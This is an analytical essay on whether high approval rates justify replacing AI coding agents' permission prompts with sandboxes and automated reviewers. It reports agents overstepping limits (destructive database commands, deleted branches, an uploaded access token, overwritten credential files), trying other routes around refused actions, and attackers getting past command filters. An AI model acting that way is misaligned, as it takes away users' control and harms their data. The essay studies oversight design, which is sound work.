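# High approval rates as an argument for removing AI agents' permission prompts

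## What are permission prompts, and what do vendors conclude from how often users approve them?

AI coding agents are programs that use a language model to carry out software tasks largely without human help. The model reads and edits files, runs commands on the user's computer, and uses the results to choose its next step. Well-known examples are Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex (OpenAI), Kiro (Amazon) and Cursor. A wrong command can delete a week's work or send a password to a stranger, so these products have usually asked the user to allow or refuse each riskier action before it runs. Such a request is called a permission prompt.

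In 2026 Anthropic and Amazon reported that users approve between 93% and 97% of permission prompts, a share known as the approval rate. Each company published its figure alongside a feature that lets a second model answer most prompts for the user, and Anthropic has since made its feature the default. Whether the figures support this change is open to dispute, because approval rates would be high if users had stopped reading the prompts or if agents rarely proposed anything bad.

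### What happens when an agent asks

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes a user asking Kiro, Amazon's agent, to fix a failing test. Kiro asks for permission to run the test suite, and the user says yes. It asks again before editing the source file, and a third time before rerunning the tests. Each question makes sense on its own, and someone who wants the test fixed has no reason to refuse any of them.

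The model only proposes actions, such as shell commands. The product around it checks each proposal against a set of rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the user to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code's manual setting allows reading and searching files without approval, but requires approval for editing files and for shell commands outside a built-in list of read-only ones. Under OpenAI's `on-request` policy, Codex works freely inside a restricted area and asks only when it needs to go beyond it, so an approval in Codex means something somewhat different from one in Claude Code.

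The user can usually do more than say yes or no. Kiro lets the user allow the action once, deny it once, or create a rule that allows or denies such actions from then on. In Claude Code, "Yes, don't ask again" lasts until the end of the session for file edits, and permanently for a given shell command in a given project. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, newer versions also let the user respond to a shell command prompt by approving the command and handing the rest of the session to the automated reviewer. A refusal doesn't always stop the agent. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, watched the agent try another way, and could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit.

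Now suppose the tests still fail because the database is out of date, and the agent proposes a command to restructure it, but the command points at the live database that customers use. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions attempts like this from the company's internal incident log, along with deleted remote branches and an engineer's access token that an agent uploaded to an internal computing cluster. A harmful request is a prompted action that an informed user would refuse. It may come from an error, from an attack (typically instructions hidden in a file or web page the agent reads), or from overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked with no attacker involved.

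Suppose an agent raises 1,000 prompts, of which 5 are harmful requests. The base rate, the share of all prompts that are harmful requests, is 0.5%. If the reviewer refuses 4 of those 5, the catch rate is 80%. If the reviewer also refuses 10 of the 995 harmless requests, the false alarm rate is about 1%. The reviewer has then approved 986 of the 1,000 prompts, so the approval rate is 98.6%. Anthropic and Amazon have published approval rates from everyday use, but no base rate, catch rate or false alarm rate for the same prompts.

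Users and vendors have several ways to cut down on the asking:

- An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a type of action run without a prompt. A rule for `npm test` covers one command, while a rule for everything that starts with `python` covers almost anything, since a Python script can do nearly whatever its user can.
- Bypass mode turns permission prompts off altogether. The setting is called `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code and `trust-all-tools` in Kiro. The Codex equivalent, Full Access, lifts the limits on files and networks as well.
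- A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. The limits are set in advance, and most commands inside them then run without a question.
- An automated reviewer is a separate model that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of the user. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, OpenAI and Cursor call theirs Auto-review, and Amazon's is "Approve for me".

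### The published rates

Anthropic gave its first figure in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) and a higher one in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Amazon's figure comes from Giri and Raina.

| Published | Product | What the vendor counted | Approval rate | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2026, Anthropic | Claude Code | Permission prompts; no period stated | 93% | Offered auto mode as an option |
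| 7 August 2026, Anthropic | Claude Code | Permission prompts; no period stated | 97% | Made auto mode the default from 14 August |
| 10 November 2026, Giri and Raina | Kiro | Prompts in interactive command-line sessions over one week | 97.1% | Offered "Approve for me", off by default |

Auto mode began on 24 March as a preview for one subscription plan, and all Claude Code users could choose it from 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). From 14 August it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept their setting, though some were asked once about switching. Enterprise customers and developers who pay for the model through its API had to opt in at first. In current versions, auto mode is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

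On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again for Pro, Max and Team. The company noted that the data in its August post came only from Claude Code. An approval rate measured on a programming tool is therefore being used to support a default for many people who don't program. The case against prompts could well be stronger for them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that an office worker shouldn't be expected to judge shell commands. But that argument is based on users' expertise, and the 97% figure doesn't strengthen it.

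Neither of Anthropic's posts gives the number of users or prompts behind its figure, or a breakdown by type of action. Amazon disclosed a little more. Kiro asked before 15.8% of tool calls (single actions by the agent), or about 158 in every 1,000, and users refused four or five of those 158. Giri and Raina call the source "internal data" without saying whether the users were Amazon staff or customers.

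The approval rates of 93% in March and 97% in August aren't comparable enough to establish a trend, even though the refusal rate fell by more than half in under five months. By August, users who disliked prompts could have switched to auto mode, so different people may have been left answering them. Each new allow rule removes a string of certain approvals from the count, which lowers the approval rate, while a better model that proposes fewer foolish commands raises it. Without data on the same users and the same kinds of action at both dates, we can't tell which of these changed the rate, or whether users became any less careful. Kiro's 97.1% doesn't confirm Claude Code's 97% either, because the two products may require approval for different actions.

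### The argument and its four versions

No vendor sets out the whole argument as a list of steps. Assembled from their posts, it goes roughly like this:

1. Users approve nearly all permission prompts.
2. An approval rate that high shows that users mostly don't examine what they approve.
3. Prompts that users don't examine stop few harmful requests.
4. Prompts cost time, and they push some users towards broad allow rules or bypass mode.
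5. A sandbox or an automated reviewer stops at least as many harmful requests at a lower cost.
6. So sandboxes and automated reviewers should take the place of most prompts by default.

The approval rate establishes only the first premise on the list. Most of the dispute is over the inference that users aren't looking. Anthropic made this inference cautiously in August, saying that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but that a 97% approval rate suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively". In support, it noted that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people do push back in the same product. However, rejecting a plan in Claude Code means choosing "No, keep planning" and telling the agent what to change, which is an ordinary step in working out what one wants. Users have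 much less to disagree with when the agent asks to run the tests.

Much of the disagreement comes from running together four different complaints about prompts.

One conclusion is that prompts waste time, because almost every request is harmless and the user already knows the answer. Amazon relies on this argument more than the other vendors do. Giri and Raina say that prompts let users stop an action they didn't expect, but "only add value when the decision is real", and they quote a colleague who had faced 15 approval requests for basic things such as listing a directory. On this view, the users who approve 97% of prompts are behaving sensibly.

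A more worrying complaint is that users pay less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate, which is called approval fatigue. When Anthropic wrote about containing its agents, it put the 93% figure right beside the claim that people look less closely the more approvals they see. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains the reasoning most clearly, by comparing two imaginary guards for the same agent. One asks the user five times, and the user reads each request. The other asks hundreds of times. By the three-hundredth harmless request, the user is approving out of habit and misses a malicious one, so the second guard protects less than the first. This fatigue matters only if some of the requests are harmful.

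Vendors also argue that prompts drive users to turn them off altogether. This is OpenAI's main argument. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) say that frequent approvals lead users to choose Full Access, to write allow rules as broad as every command beginning with `python`, or to approve things they don't understand. They also cite the productivity lost while agents wait for approval. They give no human approval rate, and their argument doesn't depend on one. Amazon makes the same point about `trust-all-tools`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) offers some outside support, since it counts automatic approval as a factor in 80 of 290 incident reports.

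The last complaint is that something else can review an agent's actions better than users do. Anthropic's August post relies mostly on this argument, and its evidence includes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers seldom stopped a planted dangerous command. If the claim is true, the approval rate hardly matters, because a reviewer with a much higher catch rate and a tolerable false alarm rate would be preferable even if users refused half of the requests they saw.

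These complaints are compatible, and the vendors mostly combine them. Anthropic uses all four. Amazon uses the first three, though it mentions fatigue only briefly. OpenAI puts friction first and adds its own tests of the automated reviewer. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* promises longer runs with fewer interruptions, which is the friction argument. The timing suggests that the approval rate didn't start the move away from prompts, at least at Anthropic, which described its sandbox in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) five months before it published the 93% figure.

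### Removing prompts, replacing them and asking fewer

"Getting rid of permission prompts" can mean three things that differ a lot in risk. Removing them means that actions run without review, as in bypass mode. Replacing them means that another reviewer judges the same requests instead of the user. OpenAI states in its *Auto-review* documentation that the feature changes only the reviewer and leaves the sandbox and approval policy as they were. Reducing them means that the user still decides, but about fewer actions, because a sandbox or an allow rule handles the rest. Anthropic reports that its sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

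Actual products combine these approaches. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran within the sandbox with no individual review, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode. An automated reviewer took the user's place for all 720, allowing 713 and refusing 7. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. In bypass mode, all 10,000 would have run unchecked.

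Kiro's mix of permission rules and automated review leaves the user slightly more to do. In a week of internal use, the rules decided about 70% of actions and the automated reviewer handled the other 30%. The reviewer sent about 2% of its share to the user, or roughly six prompts per 1,000 actions. Claude Code's auto mode allows file reads and most edits inside the project, and sends most shell commands and network requests to its reviewer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it goes back to prompting the user.

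All three vendors warn against bypass mode, so none of them is arguing for removing prompts without putting something in their place. If they want to replace the user, they need to compare the user's catch rate with the replacement's, and if they want to ask the user less often, they need a way to choose which prompts to keep. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which simulated approval policies under assumed levels of fatigue, concluded that cutting prompts helps only if the remaining ones are the ones that matter.

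### The case for keeping prompts

A safeguard against rare events should approve almost every request. If one prompt in 200 is harmful, a flawless reviewer approves 99.5% of them, and one that approved only 80% would block too many harmless requests to be useful. The vendors' automated reviewers also have high approval rates. OpenAI's approves around 99% of the requests that reach it, while Amazon's settles roughly 97% without asking the user and blocks under 1%. Nobody concludes from those numbers that the models are approving reflexively. The vendors can reasonably answer that they have tested their reviewers separately, on dangerous actions for which they knew the right decision, but their argument then depends on those tests rather than on the approval rate.

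A 3% refusal rate may also matter more than it sounds. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. At 100 prompts a day, 3% is three refusals, or about sixty in a working month. If even one refusal in a hundred prevented something as serious as the loss of a live database, a user would avoid such a loss every couple of months on average, and most people would accept a lot of clicking for that. However, no vendor has said what users were refusing, and many refusals may concern minor choices, such as which library to use.

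Prompts may also have benefits that the approval record shows only as approvals or doesn't show at all. A developer who expects prompts may stay at the keyboard, word the task more narrowly, or notice from a harmless request that the agent has misunderstood. Prompts may also deter attackers, who have to consider that a person might check what the agent is doing.

People can defend permission prompts without defending their current design. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, which gives users very little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* says that practitioners' habits of repeated approval may reflect fatigue or the need to keep working more than growing trust, and recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. A 97% approval rate could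 therefore reflect badly designed prompts as much as the people answering them. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, objects that the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automated reviewer over which users have little or no control.

Anthropic conceded part of this case when it first published the 93% figure. In its March post, it called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been running in bypass mode, but told other users, "If you are manually approving every action carefully, it's arguably a regression". In August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, but the default had changed from manual to auto mode. Anthropic claimed in the August post that auto mode is safer than the way a typical user handles prompts. That may be true even if a careful minority does better by hand. Those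 users can switch back to manual mode with a keystroke, but they first need to know that they have a reason to.

### What the vendors stand to gain

Vendors charge for the use of their models, by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and an agent that runs for hours uses a model more than one that waits for a click. They are fairly open about wanting longer runs. At the launch in March, Anthropic complained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that under the old default a user couldn't start a large task and walk away. In its August post, Anthropic says that auto mode makes models built for long work more practical, and that Team and Enterprise users who adopt it ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging). The keenest and busiest programmers probably adopt such a feature first, which may explain part of the 25%, and Anthropic doesn't say how it allowed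 for this.

The vendors' interest weakens the approval rates as evidence, because the companies that published them also chose what to count and what to leave out. It doesn't make their argument wrong, since users want finished work too and a vendor's reputation suffers if its agent wipes a customer's database. The programmer Simon Willison had a similar reaction to the August change. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially for attacks that arrive inside a software package the agent has ordinary reasons to install.

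## What can an approval rate alone show about how well people review?

An approval rate depends on both how often agents propose something harmful and how users respond. A user who reads every request carefully and a user who barely looks can both approve 97% of prompts.

### One equation with three unknowns

When users refuse a prompt, the request is either harmful or harmless. How many harmful requests they refuse depends on how common such requests are and what share of them users catch. Users also refuse some harmless requests, by mistake or because they would rather do the job another way. Adding the two together gives:

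refusal rate = base rate × catch rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate

A 97% approval rate means people refused 3% of permission prompts. Vendors have published only approval rates.

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. The share of animals in a herd that test positive depends on how common the disease is, how often the test detects it and how often it flags a healthy animal. In *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, Lewis and Torgerson (2012) write this relationship as an equation and point out that it has three unknowns, while the data supply only one piece of information. Similarly, another million permission prompts would give a more precise approval rate but leave the three rates behind it just as uncertain.

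Suppose agents raise 10,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful requests, and users approve 97%. That leaves 300 refusals, which could come from either of these reviewers:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests (out of 10) | 10 | 1.4 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (out of 9,990) | 290 | 298.6 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 13.6% |
| False alarm rate | 2.90% | 2.99% |
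| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Paid testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. At that rate, the inattentive reviewer lets through eight or nine of the ten harmful requests on average, while the careful reviewer lets through none. The two have identical approval rates, and their false alarm rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

This example is probably unrealistic, because a person who stops reading would refuse fewer harmless requests too. Someone who clicks yes to everything has an approval rate of 100%. But when harm is this rare, nearly all of the change in the approval rate comes from harmless requests. If the false alarm rate stays fixed and the catch rate falls from 100% to 13.6%, the approval rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points, which wouldn't be visible after a vendor rounds the figure to a whole number.

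An approval rate mostly measures how willing users are to refuse harmless requests. Inferring how they treat harmful ones requires assuming that they review both the same way, which could easily be false. An experienced developer might approve every test run without reading it and still stop to check a command that deletes a database. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully.

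Information beyond the approval rate can show how well people review. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) describe a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate study had measured the test's error rates on people whose infection status was known from a more reliable test. Edwards and colleagues used those rates to correct the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. Similarly, an experimenter could show users permission requests already known to be harmful or harmless and count how many of each they refuse.

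Lewis and Torgerson describe another method, which needs no answer key. If two reviewers judge the same prompts in two groups of users with different base rates, their agreements and disagreements are enough to estimate both reviewers' catch rates and false alarm rates, along with the two base rates. A vendor could try this with users and an automated reviewer. However, the standard version assumes that the reviewers err independently, and a command that looks harmless to a person may look harmless to a model for the same reason.

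### What the 97% figure does establish

The refusal rate is a weighted average of the catch rate and the false alarm rate, so it lies between them. If users are at least as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, a 3% refusal rate means that their false alarm rate is at most 3% and their catch rate is at least 3%. Edwards and colleagues describe the same kind of limits for medical tests, where an observed rate rules out some combinations of error rates but doesn't determine which of the rest is correct. The limit on false alarms shows that users seldom obstruct harmless work, but the limit on the catch rate is nearly useless because it allows anything from 3% to 100%.

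Users can't have stopped harm more often than they refused, so they stopped it at no more than 3 prompts in 100. They approved the other 97, and those actions went ahead just as they would have without a prompt. The vendors are right to cite the approval rate to show how often prompts interrupt people without changing what the agent does.

When harmful prompts are rare, though, the share of prompts at which a reviewer stops harm is far below that 3% ceiling. In the worked example, only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, so even the careful reviewer stops harm at just 0.1% of prompts, and the inattentive reviewer does so at about 0.014%.

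At this base rate, a user who sees 100 prompts a day meets a harmful request about once every ten working days. If they refuse three prompts a day, they refuse around 30 in that time. The careful reviewer stops every harmful request, while the inattentive one stops about one every fifteen weeks. The two would look much the same to an observer who sees only the number of refusals, and perhaps to the users themselves.

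Harmful requests are rare, so 29 of the careful reviewer's 30 refusals fall on harmless ones. Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Lewis and Torgerson give the example of a blood test for tuberculosis in cattle that detects about 91% of infections and correctly clears 96.5% of healthy animals. In a herd where about 1% of the animals are infected, only one in five that test positive has the disease.

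### Good reviewers also approve nearly everything

A 97% approval rate supports Anthropic's inference that users click reflexively only if the same users would approve fewer prompts when paying attention. The figure is strong evidence of inattention if they would approve only 80%, but no evidence if they would still approve about 97%.

Automated reviewers give a rough idea of how high an approval rate can be when the reviewer still catches bad requests. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the real requests that reached it. When Trębacz and colleagues tested it, it refused 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach and 99.3% of artificial attacks through hidden instructions. Anthropic reported in March that its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and caught 83% of real cases in which an agent had overreached, though there were only 52 such cases. Both reviewers seem to interfere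 with ordinary work less often than users do, and both caught most of the overreach in these tests.

OpenAI's reviewer accepted 99.1% of requests that users had already approved. The sample presumably leaves out requests that users refused, which would push the rate up. The measure also counts agreement as success, so the reviewer's score would improve if it and a user both approved something harmful. The 99.1% therefore shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what users allow, but gives little evidence about whether users were right to allow it.

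An attentive person might also refuse more than these models do. OpenAI built its reviewer to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, whereas a user may object to an action because it is a clumsy way to do the job. So the right benchmark for human users is probably somewhat below 99%. Anthropic's inference depends on how far below, but nobody has published a figure.

Critics have drawn the same inference about the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests from federal agencies. They called it a rubber stamp because it denied only 11 of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, an approval rate of 99.97%. Clarke, in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, argued that the rate by itself is not meaningful evidence of neglect, because government lawyers know what the judges will accept and have little reason to file requests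 that would lose. The approval rate also doesn't show how the judges influenced requests. Over three months in 2013, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes after the court made inquiries or took action.

The comparison with agents is imperfect because agents have less reason than government lawyers to hold back bad requests. Lawyers lose time and reputation when a judge turns them down, while an agent loses very little. But most actions that trigger permission prompts are still likely to be harmless. Claude Code's manual mode asks about whole types of action, whether or not the particular command looks dangerous. When a system prompts this way, users will probably approve nearly every request.

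Clarke still thought the court's secrecy and one-sided hearings were reasonable concerns. Similarly, users of coding agents may be badly inattentive, but it would take evidence other than a high approval rate to show it.

### Do rejected plans show that users ignore prompts?

Anthropic compares the 39% of plans that Claude Code users reject with the 3% of permission prompts they reject. The comparison shows that users don't agree to everything, but it's much weaker evidence that they would refuse more prompts if they read them.

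People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, since rejecting a plan is also a way to ask for changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, users can edit a plan themselves instead of rejecting it, but someone who only wants a clearer explanation will probably reject it.

Plannotator's *What 370 Files Reveal About How You Plan* (2026) analyzes the records of one developer, who denied or revised 202 plans in 71 days. The most common reason, at 25.7%, was that the agent hadn't explained what it was building and why. Another 16.8% were requests for clarification, and 7.4% were checks on risk or on the agent's confidence. In one comment, the developer wrote, "I'm denying so you can create a diff", which isn't an objection to the plan. One person's habits can't represent those of all Claude Code users, but they illustrate that a rejection may have little to do with safety.

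A larger survey supports this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% mentioned a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said they step in because the agent is about to run a risky or destructive command. People can spot a misunderstanding of the task much more easily in a plan than in a single command.

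Plans also contain more to disagree with. Suppose a user objects to 3% of individual steps and rejects any plan with at least one objectionable step. A plan with 16 independent steps then has a 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%, chance of rejection. Real steps aren't independent, and many users will let a small flaw pass, so the exact match with Anthropic's rates is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. Still, a user could produce both rates by applying the same standard to plans and prompts.

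Once a user has approved a plan, the prompts that follow mostly concern work they have agreed to. They should have fewer objections left, having dealt with earlier ones during planning.

Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for what Anthropic suspects, because they asked the same people about both kinds of review. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among other developers was 67%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. So developers who review their agents' code carefully don't seem to review the agents' actions more closely than other developers do.

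However, the 61% includes every developer who often waved through even one of the survey's seven types of action. For any single type, the share of all respondents was much lower, ranging from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, external services or connected tools. The figures are also self-reported, and nobody checked whether the approved actions were harmful.

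In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default, with some choosing more than one answer. Respondents probably overstate how carefully they review. But if their answers are even roughly right, there are many careful reviewers and many inattentive ones, and a product-wide approval rate combines them without showing the proportion of each.

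### When is a prompt worth its cost?

Knowing the catch rate still wouldn't settle whether to keep a prompt, because that also depends on how much damage it prevents and how much time it takes. Compared with running the action unreviewed, a prompt pays for itself when:

base rate × catch rate × loss > cost of the prompt

Here the loss is the average damage from a harmful request that goes through, and the cost is mainly the value of the user's time. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, each harmful request would cause a $10,000 loss, and answering a prompt takes 10 seconds of a developer's time at $100 an hour, or about $0.28. These figures are assumed because no vendor has published measurements of them.

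At a catch rate of 13.6%, the average prompt prevents $0.14 of damage, half of what it costs. At 90%, it prevents $0.90, more than three times its cost. The break-even catch rate is about 28%, and two groups of users with the same approval rate could easily fall on opposite sides of it.

The answer depends just as much on the other inputs. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, the benefits of prompts are ten times larger and exceed the costs even with the inattentive reviewer. The same happens if the average loss is $100,000. Averages like this can depend heavily on a few disasters.

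Using 10 seconds for both reviewers also favors the careful one, who presumably takes longer. Under the original assumptions, a reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate breaks even at about 5 seconds per prompt, and one with a 90% catch rate at about 32 seconds. A two-second glance that usually misses the problem could therefore be worthwhile, even though a full minute of careful study would not be. This calculation leaves out the interruption to the user's concentration, the time the agent spends waiting and the work lost when a user refuses something harmless, all of which count against prompts.

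The approval rate adds almost nothing to this calculation. Users stopped harm at no more than 3% of prompts, so if each harm would have caused a $10,000 loss, the average prompt prevented at most $300 of damage. The true value could be anywhere from practically zero to $300, and the decision depends on whether it is above or below $0.28.

Prompts are harder to justify when an automated reviewer is available. If that reviewer already stops 90% of harmful requests, a prompt can prevent damage only from the remaining 10%. Under the same assumptions, and if the user and the automated reviewer make mistakes independently, even a user with a 90% catch rate would prevent only about $0.09 of damage per prompt. Prompting for every request would cost three times what it saves, so prompts would be worth adding only where harm is more common, the possible loss is larger, or the automated reviewer is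 more likely to miss the harm.

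## Which users and actions does the approval rate leave out?

The approval rate covers only actions that triggered a permission prompt, and only for users who still had prompts turned on. It leaves out actions that ran without a prompt because the product treated them as safe, an allow rule covered them, or the user had switched to bypass mode.

### Most actions never trigger a prompt

Kiro asked for approval before only 15.8% of tool calls in the week that Giri and Raina analyzed, so its approval rate leaves out the other 84.2%. In an illustrative snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the share was 7.2% (720 of 10,000 actions), though they caution that it depends on the task and the sandbox setup.

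Kiro's 15.8% may understate how often people with prompts turned on see them. Giri and Raina don't say whether the total includes tool calls from sessions with `trust-all-tools` on. If it does, and those sessions' share of tool calls matches their share of sessions (13.4%), then prompts appeared before about 18% of the calls in the other sessions.

The approval rate doesn't count actions that skip the prompt, however much harm they do. These actions are probably safer on average, since many only read files or edit code that the user can restore, but some do damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* notes that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents write to any file in the project without asking. It cites cases in which agents used this access to overwrite credential files, change the editor's security settings or discard uncommitted work. In 52 of its 290 reports, part of the problem was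 a filter that checked the text of shell commands rather than their effects. Some attackers ran their own code by adding arguments to a command that the filter always allowed.

How often a product asks for permission also directly affects its approval rate. Suppose a developer gets 1,000 requests and approves 970 of them, or 97%. They then add an allow rule for running the tests, which removes 600 routine requests that they had always approved. They make the same decisions about the rest, and now approve 370 of 400, or 92.5%. If the product instead started asking before every file read, and the developer approved 1,000 extra requests, the rate would rise to 98.5%. A vendor could therefore raise its approval rate by adding unnecessary prompts, and then use that rate to argue for removing prompts.

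### How many users avoid the prompts

The vendors' posts include figures on users who bypass prompts. Anthropic's figures are from June 2026, two months before it changed the default.

| Product | Workaround | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Creating an allow rule for shell commands by hand | 49.5% of active command-line users |
| Claude Code | Ever using bypass mode, or choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% of users |
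| Claude Code | Starting in bypass mode | 25% of interactive sessions |
| Kiro | Starting with `trust-all-tools` | 13.4% of sessions in one week |
| Codex, inside OpenAI | Allowing every command that begins with `python` | "A sizable minority" of users |

Many of the Claude Code rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one covering interpreters such as Python or Node, which allows nearly as much. The wording leaves some doubt about whether these are percentages of all active command-line users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, which seems the more natural reading, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that lets arbitrary code run. If they cover only users who wrote a rule, about half of those users did, or roughly a quarter of active users. Anthropic adds that the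 share is growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

The 62% figure is harder to interpret. Someone who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command counts the same as someone who works in bypass mode every day, although the first person has given up very little oversight.

The session figures are more informative because they count how often people worked without prompts from the start. But Anthropic doesn't say how many of its bypass sessions ran inside a sandbox or on a disposable machine, where turning prompts off may be sensible. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment.

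OpenAI gives no percentages, but Trębacz and colleagues mention one configuration file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, so the agent could start an unrestricted copy of itself.

The security company UpGuard collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Its *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) reports that one in five developers had let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. UpGuard sells protection against such risks, and people who publish their local settings may be less careful than most. Still, this evidence comes from outside the vendors, which makes it harder to dismiss their figures as a product of how they count.

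### The missing data could push the rate either way

The approval rate may leave out the least careful users because they have turned prompts off. Wu and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared how much autonomy developers gave agents in 11 kinds of work with how often the developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more often without close review, and they didn't make up for it with more safeguards. If these developers are also the most likely to turn prompts off, the users who still answer prompts are more careful than users as a whole.

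According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. The approval rate may therefore leave out people who know the agent well and still watch it work.

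An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught something harmful, though. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons has no separate entry for stopping a dangerous action. The figures also don't show that experience changes people, since those who reach 750 sessions were probably keener on agents to begin with.

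Allow rules also affect which requests are counted. A narrow rule removes harmless requests, while a broad one can remove dangerous requests as well, and the approval rate reveals little about these changes. It also doesn't measure whether users refuse the harmful requests they do see. In an invented example, two developers get 500 prompts each, 5 of them harmful. The careful developer refuses 25 prompts, including all 5 harmful ones, for an approval rate of 95%. The hasty developer refuses 5 harmless prompts and approves all the harmful ones, for an approval rate of 99%.

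| What changes | Prompts left | Refusals | Approval rate | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 30 | 97% | 5 |
| Narrow rules silence 600 harmless requests that both would approve | 400 | 30 | 92.5% | 5 |
| Broad rules silence 60% of each person's requests, harmful ones included | 400 | 12 | 97% | 8 |
| The hasty developer turns on bypass mode | 500 | 25 | 95% | 5 |
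| The careful developer turns on bypass mode | 500 | 5 | 99% | 10 |

In this example, broad rules let three more harmful actions run without changing the approval rate. When the hasty developer switches to bypass mode, the rate falls and people appear more careful, although nobody's behavior has improved. The switch does no extra harm because that developer wasn't catching any harmful actions.

All of these changes are probably happening at once, and the published figures don't show which has the largest effect. A vendor could find out by following the same users over time and reporting approval rates for each type of action, including how users answered each type of request before they wrote a rule for it.

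### How often automatic approval appears in incident reports

Workarounds matter mainly if they allow harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* offers the broadest evidence on this, from 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub issues, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a government database of security flaws. The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, then reviewed its labels. They left out cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

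User review was counted as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sound decision. Some reports fell into both groups. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

The study can't show how much automatic approval raises the risk. The 80 reports are 28% of the 290 total, which would be alarming if 5% of agent use ran without prompts but unremarkable if 30% did. For a very rough comparison, 25% of Claude Code's interactive sessions began in bypass mode in June. The similarity between the two percentages doesn't show that bypass mode is safe either, because they come from different products and periods, and only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm. The other 132 describe possible attacks or weaknesses.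 People working without prompts may also give agents longer and riskier tasks.

The other causes help show how much to expect from prompts. The researchers blamed the model in 168 reports and the surrounding product in 218, while user review played a part in 105. They also argue that excessive and uninformative prompts drive users to allow everything. That is plausible for people who face hundreds of prompts in a session, but incident reports are weak evidence of why most users change a setting.

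### Is no review at all the real alternative?

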